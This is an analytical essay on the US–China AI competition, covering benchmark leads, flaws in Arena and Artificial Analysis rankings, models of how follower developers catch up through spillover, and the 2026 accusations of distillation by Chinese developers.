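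These figures count models, so OpenAI replacing its own o1-mini with o1 counts as a change. To show how often one company overtook another, the table combines Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models with Epoch AI's later scores and Fable 5's record, as reported by ProPakistani. It uses Epoch AI's release dates and starts with OpenAI's first reasoning models.

| Developer in front | From | With | ECI | Days in front |
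|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 137 | 200 |
| Google | 31 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 145 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 147 | 216 |
| Google | 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154 | 70 |
| Google | 19 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 157 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158 | 96 |
| Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 161 | |

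OpenAI led for 582 of the 635 days before Fable 5, or 92 percent of the time. The period therefore doesn't fit Huntington's dashes well, even though the lead changed hands seven times in a little over 14 months. Google took the lead three times and held it for less than four weeks each time.

The exact count could easily change, because many of the margins are tiny. In Epoch AI's scores from around the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro, so Google would have stayed in front that December. In the May 2026 scores, GPT-5.2 Pro was ahead by less than one point. xAI's Grok 4 was so close to o3 in July 2025 that a slightly different calculation might give it a few weeks in the lead. Even if Google had kept its lead until February 2026, OpenAI's share would still be above 80 percent.

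Anthropic's rise makes the second half of 2026 look more like an open contest. In October, Mantell and Stewart had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 169, and in November, Bogaart and colleagues had Fable 5.2 alone at the top. Google also recovered quickly. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September, 12 points below GPT-6 Astra, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 about six weeks later. That left the three companies' best models within three points of one another, which is about six weeks of progress at 2026's pace. No Chinese developer has narrowed its gap to the frontier by that much in a single release.

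## Public leaderboards and launch dates as scoreboards

News stories about who is ahead in AI often rely on Arena, a website that ranks models by popular vote, or on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Both can score a new model within a day of its launch, which makes them useful to journalists, but neither quite measures who is ahead.

### How the scores work

A visitor to Arena types a request, reads the answers of two unnamed models and votes for the better one. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026) put the total at more than 3.5 million votes. Arena converts them into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for estimating skill from paired contests. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

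1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is CAISI's formula with an opponent in place of a task, so a 400-point lead again means odds of ten to one. Two models can be compared without a direct contest, as long as a chain of other contests connects them. The method assumes that the contests are a fair sample and that preferences are consistent, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. Voters also have biases. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced corrections for two of them in one type of contest, where voters favoured the answer on the left and favoured models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation.

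Artificial Analysis averages test results instead. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current index combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in the four categories, for an average of about 26.

A model's lead on a leaderboard can depend as much on the choice of tests as on the models. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 60 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 54. In June, after revising its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the same two models at 55 and 43, doubling the American lead from 6 points to 12.

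### A lead of 2.7 percent

Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* said that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7 percent. The figure comes from Arena ratings in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of the lower rating.

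This percentage has no meaning, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, each model would win just as often, but the American lead would fall to 1.6 percent. Subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4 percent. Stanford HAI gives the 49-point gap between the best closed and open-weight models as 3.3 percent in one place and 3.4 percent in another, apparently because it divided by the higher rating once and the lower one the other time.

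Opus 4.6's 39-point lead over the ByteDance model means it should win about 56 percent of votes between the two. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best open-weight model, Vicuna-13B, by 174 points. Stanford HAI described that lead as 15.2 percent, but it corresponds to winning 73 percent of votes.

Stanford HAI was right that voters only slightly preferred the American model, by 56 to 44. But people often ask for things that both models do well, and they may not notice which of two plausible answers to a hard question is correct. In March, Arena scored DeepSeek's best model only 79 points below Anthropic's. Two months later, CAISI measured a gap of 460 points between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. The models had changed by then, but much of the difference probably comes from CAISI counting solved tasks while Arena counts answers that people liked.

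Stanford HAI warns that a model's standing on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site. But Business Today didn't mention Arena or its voters when it repeated the 2.7 percent figure and the claim that the gap had closed.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped Arena's frontend coding leaderboard on 16 July 2026. Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models* lists K3 at 1,679, Claude Fable 5 at 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618. K3's predecessor had been 18th. K3 only reached the top ten in Arena's broader text ranking, tied with Sol. It came third on the Artificial Analysis index with 57, behind Fable 5 with 60 and Sol with 59.

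Axios's next headline was *China just erased America's AI lead*, and it opened the story by declaring the "commanding lead" gone. The Nasdaq fell 1.4 percent the day after the launch. Ji and Pedone, in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, reported that K3 had added to a selloff in technology stocks, though investors were already nervous about spending on AI.

K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 in frontend coding means it should win about 57 percent of votes between the two. Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model by almost the same margin in March. That gap was described as "effectively closed", yet K3's lead in one kind of programming was taken to mean that the American lead was gone.

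In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI conceded that the model trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall, and it published results on 35 benchmarks. According to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026), K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Two-thirds of the 35 tested vision or the ability to carry out tasks with software tools, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. Using the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that K3 was about a month and a half behind the American frontier. A preliminary estimate on Epoch AI's scale put the gap at about five months.

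A week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of K3's hacking ability. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the simulated network attack described earlier, while the two strongest American models succeeded in six and seven. The institutes also used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into a working attack. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none.

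K3 was still the best open-weight model at hacking, with an overall ExploitBench score of 32 percent to GLM-5.2's 24 percent. The institutes called their results preliminary and had run only a few tests. A model that scores poorly at hacking can still be the best at building web pages, but the poor score is much harder to reconcile with the claim that America's lead in advanced AI had disappeared. Even on the index where K3 did well, the near-tie was brief. By 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5 first, with a score of 63, although a small revision had raised scores slightly.

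### Testing many versions in private

Developers can test an unreleased model on Arena under an anonymous label. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million contests and found that a few large companies were testing many versions at once and publishing only the score of the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models also compete on Arena, and they acknowledge this.

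Every rating is partly luck, so the highest of several ratings is probably a lucky one. Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice and got ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model got 1,097 and 1,059. That 38-point difference is almost exactly the gap Stanford HAI reported between the United States and China.

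Arena replied that the two scores for the identical model were within the margin of error, about 20 points either way. This is true, but a company that can publish the better of two noisy scores benefits from the noise, and the main dispute is over how much. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper gives inconsistent results, with about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in.

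Arena seems closer to the truth about the effect of luck. With a margin of error of 20 points, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high, and new votes would gradually correct this. But a company's versions usually differ, and new votes don't remove the advantage of picking the one voters like best. Arena thinks this is good because it helps companies find their best model, but it is good only if voters like models for the right reasons.

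Llama 4 gives reason to doubt Arena rankings. Meta submitted a version optimised for human preference, and Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer. There is also experimental evidence that tuning for Arena works. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's further training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is judged by an AI model rather than human voters. This is a fair objection to the exact figure, but ArenaHard results closely track Arena's own rankings.

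Arena has since tightened its rules. Under the April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. If a company releases something different from what it tested under an early-access arrangement, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Companies may still test several versions and see the results in private, although Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to cap the number of versions, perhaps at three. The rules now deal fairly well with lucky scores, but companies still have the incentive Willison had complained about, to enter many versions and show the public only the winner.

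### Matched launches

Leaderboards could also encourage companies to time their launches against each other, since a model released just after a rival's can take both first place and the attention. The evidence for this is anecdotal. Singh and colleagues note that a Google model reached the top of Arena on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model retook first place on the 21st. Google could not have developed a new model in a day, so it presumably had more than one version ready. *Kimi K2 vs Claude Opus vs GPT-5 Coding 2026*, by baeseokjae, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex appeared twenty minutes after Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted new models from xAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot between 8 and 16 July.

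Companies release models so often that some launches will coincide by chance. From February 2025 to November 2026, Anthropic launched eleven flagships and OpenAI nine. Had OpenAI chosen its dates at random, about two of its nine would have fallen within a week of an Anthropic launch. Three did (GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra), two of them just two days after an Anthropic model. That weakly suggests deliberate timing, but nine launches are too few to prove it. Companies also plan around other events. K3 came out just before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted.

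Even if companies deliberately matched their rivals' launch dates, that would be little evidence of how fast they develop models. A company with a finished model can announce it a few days earlier without having built anything faster, unless it cuts its safety tests short to do so.

### Alarm, reassurance and warships

A public ranking might calm rivals, because a government that can see how good the other side's models are has less reason to imagine the worst. Axios provided a little anecdotal support for this when it reported that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. But Axios added in the same story that this lead might have collapsed, based on a few rankings and a day's experience with K3. The joint British and American test was more reassuring, but it came a week later and covered only hacking. Fast scores seem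 more likely to cause alarm than slow ones, though this is only one episode.

The reassurance also covers only released models. Arena lists only models that the public can use, and Epoch AI has no results of its own for models that developers use only internally. By contrast, anyone comparing the French and British navies in 1861 could also count the ironclads under construction, since a half-built warship is hard to hide. When Stanford HAI took its ratings from Arena in March 2026, Anthropic's staff had probably been using Claude Mythos Preview for weeks. According to scaling01, Anthropic's documentation dates internal access to 24 February, although that may have been an earlier version of the model. The 39-point gap was therefore the Chinese lag behind a model that Anthropic had probably already surpassed.

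A model's leaderboard rating is the same whether its developer can run a thousand copies or a million, whereas a count of warships showed how much force a navy could use at once. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it lacked the compute to meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

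## How ideas spread and why a lag can persist

Chinese developers have far less compute than the American leaders, yet the best of them have mostly stayed within about eight months of the frontier. Spillover from the leaders explains much of this. A follower can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, download any weights it releases, or learn from an announcement that something can be done. It can also train on the leader's outputs (distillation) or steal the model.

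### The spread of reasoning models

OpenAI revealed a fair amount when it announced o1 in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that the company had used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to improve the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Two graphs showed accuracy rising steadily with more of this training and with more time to think. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems and GPT-4o solved 12 percent. OpenAI did not publish the training recipe, and it hid the raw chains of thought from users, partly for "competitive advantage".

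This secrecy did not hold rivals back for long. On 20 November, ten weeks after the announcement, DeepSeek (2024) previewed R1 and reported that it matched o1-preview on two sets of mathematics problems. o1-preview, the weaker version OpenAI had released, solved about 45 percent of the olympiad qualifier, so DeepSeek had not yet caught up with the full o1. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* (2026) lists the other releases: Alibaba's in November, Google's in December, Moonshot's Kimi K1.5 and the full R1 on the same day in January 2025, and xAI's and Anthropic's in February. Nearly every major developer had a reasoning model within five and a half months of o1.

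Some of this was probably parallel discovery, as Huntington would have expected, because many of the ingredients were already public. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* traces them back several years. In January 2022 Google researchers showed that models did better at mathematics after seeing worked examples, and later that year another group trained a model on its own correct reasoning. In 2023 OpenAI published 800,000 reasoning steps for training models to check reasoning step by step. In August 2024, a month before o1, a team that included Google DeepMind researchers found that giving a model more computing power while it answered could let it beat one 14 times its size, so Google was clearly already thinking along the same lines.

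o1 added proof that these ideas worked together on a large scale. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one developer has made a breakthrough, others know it is possible and work hard to repeat it. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks. If the rumour is true, Anthropic spent most of the five months before its first reasoning model on something other than working out the idea. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its rivals were further behind than the dates suggest.

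Reasoning was also unusually easy to copy. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gains to a major new method rather than to much more training compute. Later experiments by Sea AI Lab, described in *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*, found that ordinary models sometimes corrected their own mistakes before any reinforcement learning, and that the training mainly made them do so more often. A developer with a good ordinary model therefore already had much of what it needed to build a reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is little more than a guess.

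DeepSeek then published most of what OpenAI had tried to keep secret. It released R1's weights and a paper describing how it had trained the model, so anyone with a good base model and the right engineers could try the same method. Some people suspected that R1 had depended on OpenAI's outputs. Tunstall, an outside researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, could not rule this out but thought other laboratories' replications showed that the method probably worked without those outputs.

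### AlphaFold 2

The other good example comes from biology. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, by a wide margin. DeepMind outlined five features of its system at the conference but had not yet published the method. An academic team led from the University of Washington tried many ways of combining the five features, then added one of its own, a third channel that works directly with the protein's three-dimensional coordinates. The team described the resulting system, RoseTTAFold, in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021), which appeared about seven months after the contest.

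RoseTTAFold was more accurate than every contest entry except AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI reads the average scores for how well predicted shapes match real ones as about 80 percent for RoseTTAFold and 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. So a short public description was enough for a capable team to get most of the way. Baek and colleagues thought limited hardware might be one reason for the remaining difference, since it restricted the size of the models they could try. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published its full method on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper.

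### Staff and stolen weights

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. The DeepMind team that first compared rewarding a model's reasoning steps with rewarding only its final answers later noted that its members had moved to OpenAI. People also leave the largest companies for smaller ones, such as the French developer Mistral. But the largest companies pay more, and Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Overall, staff moves probably don't carry much knowledge from the leading American companies to China.

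Theft could be much faster. A trained model is a file, so a thief who copies the weights gets the finished capability without understanding how the developer produced it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that no company can currently stop a determined state from doing this. They cite a five-level security scale whose top level means resisting a well-resourced state's highest-priority operations. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and reaching four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes.

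Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that rivals may always be able to catch up by theft, provided they have the skill to use and improve what they steal. That condition matters because a stolen model lets a rival catch up on the day of the theft, but the rival still has to build the next model with its own chips and staff.

### Does copying help the follower more?

Epoch AI argues that spillover does not cancel a tenfold disadvantage in compute, mainly because it runs both ways. OpenAI and DeepSeek can read each other's papers equally easily, and if both adopt the same improvement, the tenfold gap in compute remains. Copying also takes time, because even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need a three-month training run to use it, during which the leader would keep making progress.

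The opposing argument is that a follower should be able to reach the same point as the leader with much less compute. Most of a developer's compute goes on experiments, many of which fail, and a follower that can see which approach worked need not repeat all the leader's failures. Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, thinks this could give Chinese developers a cost advantage and let them keep going longer than outsiders expect, since the leading ones publish their models and can learn from one another.

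Epoch AI replies that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has evidently not made experiments unnecessary. This is true, but to work out how much copying saves them, we would need to know what they would have spent with no leader to learn from.

Some evidence suggests that the saving is large. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the training compute a developer needs to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. At those rates, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute could match today's best model in seven to ten months.

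The estimate is very rough. The rate for individual levels of capability ranged from about twofold to thirty-thousandfold a year, and one commenter objected that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks. The post's forecast for the following year was a factor of 20, with a range from 2 to 200, which would put the delay between five months and more than three years. Still, the estimate suggests how both sides could be right. If the compute needed to match an old result falls quickly, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's results after a delay, and it can stay in business for years without getting closer to the frontier.

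### Gan's follower equation

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this into an equation, as part of a study of whether rival countries could agree to pause AI development. Each month,

follower's progress = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Delta (δ) is the fraction of the capability gap that spillover closes each month. A follower far behind the leader has a lot to copy, so it gains quickly. As it catches up, it has less left to copy, and once it is level it can advance only through its own research.

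Catching up can take much longer than the calendar lag if the follower relies on copying. Suppose a follower is six months behind and keeping pace when the leader halts. If the follower relies only on its own research and progresses at a steady speed, it will reach the leader's position in six months. If it relies on copying, it will slow down as it gets closer and take longer.

Gan uses this relationship to work out how much the follower copies. The illustrative calibration assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under these assumptions, spillover closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

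Nobody has measured that 81 percent, and it depends heavily on the assumptions. In a simpler version with constant speeds, the same 12-month catch-up time implies 94 percent if the follower starts four months behind and 58 percent if it starts eight months behind. The calibrated follower is also very weak. Its own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would have about six times that much compute. For the better-equipped Chinese companies, 81 percent may well be too high.

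### A lag that settles

A toy calculation shows what happens if the leader keeps going. Suppose the leader advances at a constant speed *v*, and the follower's own research advances at a constant speed *u*. If the capability gap is *G*, then each month it changes by

*v* − *u* − δ*G*

The leader widens the gap by *v*, while the follower narrows it by *u* through research and by δ*G* through copying. The gap stops changing when these balance, at *G* = (*v* − *u*)/δ. Dividing by the leader's speed turns this into a calendar lag:

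lag = (1 − *u*/*v*)/δ

If the follower's own research is a fifth as fast as the leader's, and spillover closes a tenth of the gap each month, the lag settles at 0.8/0.1 = 8 months. Halving the spillover rate δ doubles the lag to 16 months.

| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's speed | Lag if δ = 0.10 | Lag if δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 16 months |
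| 50% | 5 months | 10 months |
| 90% | 1 month | 2 months |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The eight-month figure does not support the measured lags, since its inputs are round numbers chosen for convenience. A follower that copied a tenth of the gap every month would never fall more than ten months behind, even if it did no research of its own. But a follower whose own research is slower than the leader's never catches up, however fast it copies.

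RAND, an American research organisation, contrasts two views of an early lead in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In one, rivals imitate the leader and erode its advantage, while in the other the leader may pull away permanently. The toy calculation gives a third possibility, in which rivals copy every advance within months but the same developer or country stays in front.

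That is quite different from Huntington's reset. Suppose a new kind of model did wipe out the old lead. With *u*/*v* = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the follower would be four months behind again after seven months, and the lag would keep growing towards eight months. Stealing the leader's weights would have much the same effect, because the thief would draw level and then start to fall behind unless it stole again. The arrival of reasoning models looks a little like this, since it brought China close to the United States before the gap widened again. But that is only one case, and the frontier had started moving faster in the meantime.

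The calculation also helps explain why first place has changed hands repeatedly among American companies but never gone to a Chinese one. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do research at about the same speed, the settled lag between them is close to zero, and small things like release timing decide who is ahead in a given month. A company several months behind can rarely take the lead through that kind of luck.

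### What overtaking would take

To get ahead and stay there, the follower's own research has to become faster than the leader's. Copying can only bring it level, because after that there is nothing left to copy. To speed up its research, the follower would need more compute, better researchers, or a way to get much more out of the ones it has.

The leader could also slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that more compute and data bring diminishing returns, which would make advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. A leader could also pause deliberately or run into trouble. But on Gan's assumptions, it could cut the share of its compute it uses to improve its models from 50 percent to just under 1 percent without being overtaken, although the follower would end up right behind it.

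A leader that is overtaken can regain the lead. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader stops for three years and the follower overtakes it. The leader then restarts with all the compute it added during the pause, and within four months it is the first to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower, with no one to copy, had been moving at about an eighth of the speed the leader could manage. This result depends heavily on how weak the follower is. With more equal compute, the leader could not stop for nearly as long and still regain the lead.

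The equation probably favors the follower in one respect, because it assumes that copying takes no compute. A follower short of chips cannot use everything it learns, so cutting its compute might reduce δ as well as *u*. The equation also leaves out anything the leader learns from the follower. A Chinese developer that found a much better method would keep its advantage only until American developers copied the method, and they would have more compute to use it with. Copying it might not take long if the Chinese developer published its weights and its recipe, as DeepSeek did with R1.

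## Training on a rival's outputs

A leading developer can keep its training recipe secret, but its customers have to see its model's answers. A rival can collect those answers and train its own model on them. This is called distillation, with the original model as the teacher and the new one as the student. Developers routinely distill their own models to make small, cheap versions of large, expensive ones. Distillation between rivals became a diplomatic issue in 2026, because American companies and then the US government accused Chinese developers of using fake accounts to distill American models on a huge scale.

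### From probabilities to text

Before writing each token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), trained a student model to match all of a teacher model's probabilities, not just its top answer.

For a language model, this means giving teacher and student the same text and comparing what each expects next. If the teacher's score for token *i* is z_i, its probability is

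p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

The developer chooses the temperature, T, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The student's probabilities, q_i, come from its own scores in the same way. Training then adjusts the student to reduce the loss

L = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

averaged over a large amount of text. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Hinton and his colleagues also added a term that rewards the correct answer where it is known.

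Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 8 percent and Melbourne 2 percent. At a temperature of 2, these become 69, 21 and 10 percent, so the less likely answers have more influence on training. The student learns the right answer and that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

Anyone can do this with an open-weight teacher, because they can run the model and read off its scores. A closed model's API usually returns only text, or at most the probabilities of a few leading tokens. A rival therefore has to send the teacher a great many prompts, save the answers, throw out the bad ones and train the student to predict the rest. If the teacher answered prompt *x* with the tokens y_1 to y_n, the loss is

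L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where each q is the probability the student gave to the teacher's next token, having seen the prompt and the answer so far.

In the Australian example, the student now trains only on the answer "Canberra", which pushes its probability for that answer towards 100 percent. If the rival asked the same question thousands of times, Sydney would appear in 8 percent of the answers, and on average the loss would be the same as in the original method at a temperature of 1. But nobody wants to pay for thousands of answers just to measure the teacher's uncertainty. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on text alone, though nearly everyone uses it.

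Text is much better at transferring ways of working. A long worked solution shows which steps to try, when to check a result and when to use a software tool. A student that already knows the relevant mathematics may need only such examples to use it well. The teacher can also write new problems for the student or grade its answers, which helps with reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

### What the copies can do

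DeepSeek's experiment with R1 is the clearest public evidence. The company trained four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's written answers and tested them on AIME (the olympiad qualifying exam), MATH (mostly easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
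| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but very little of its ability on GPQA. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent, and the student's 33.8 percent is not much better. A small model may not be able to store that much scientific knowledge. The table doesn't show how much the students gained, since the Qwen models could already solve some of these problems.

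Epoch AI tried to estimate the gain from distillation by comparing it with the extra initial training an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same scores. Matching the distilled model would have taken several times as much compute on GPQA and at least a hundred times as much on MATH. Such a large difference suggests that neither test is a good guide to the saving across everything a model can do.

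Evidence on broader ability is weaker. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods used to train it. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. But the mini models do noticeably worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concluded from all this that distillation can cut compute several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

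Distillation doesn't take much data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used far less in a November 2024 paper, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a large Qwen model.

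### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Lawfare says Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic gave the most detailed account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

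Anthropic later accused Alibaba too. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from an American policy organisation, gives the Alibaba figure and dates the activity to between 22 April and 5 June. In September Anthropic made a new and larger claim about Moonshot, which Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports. These are Anthropic's own counts:

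| Accused company | Date of accusation | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | More than 28.8 million |
| Moonshot AI | September 2026 | More than 23 million |

Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, or nearly 8,000 per exchange. If DeepSeek's exchanges were about as long, it got a little over 1 billion tokens, well short of the 4 billion needed to distill R1. DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies' models, but its use of Claude alone seems too small to explain much of its success.

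Anthropic said it had traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, payment patterns and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It said other companies had seen some of the same activity. But it didn't publish the underlying records, and it has an interest in the outcome as a competitor and as a supporter of the chip controls it said the findings justified. SCSP, which favours stronger protection for American models, notes that nobody has independently verified the counts.

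The US government has gone further than the companies. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had named in February. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

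The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in late September, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the Claude models on the list, though DeepSeek may have used some of the listed models for later versions of V3.

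They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. That is possible, but Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot launched K3. A model of K3's size takes much longer to build, so Fable 5's answers could probably have affected only the last stages of training. The Trump administration had made a similar accusation in July. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for it and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Shen's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, belongs to Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused a month earlier.

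### The Chinese response

The accused companies have mostly let their government reply. They had not answered the American companies' accusations by 20 July, according to *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's coverage. After the September advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US government acted on them, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the Chinese government had also accused American companies in July of training their models on Chinese data.

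The ministry is right about the technique, but that doesn't answer the accusation about fake accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Breaking a supplier's terms is not necessarily a crime, though, and AsiaOne notes that distillation is legal. When US Commerce Department officials complained at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment.

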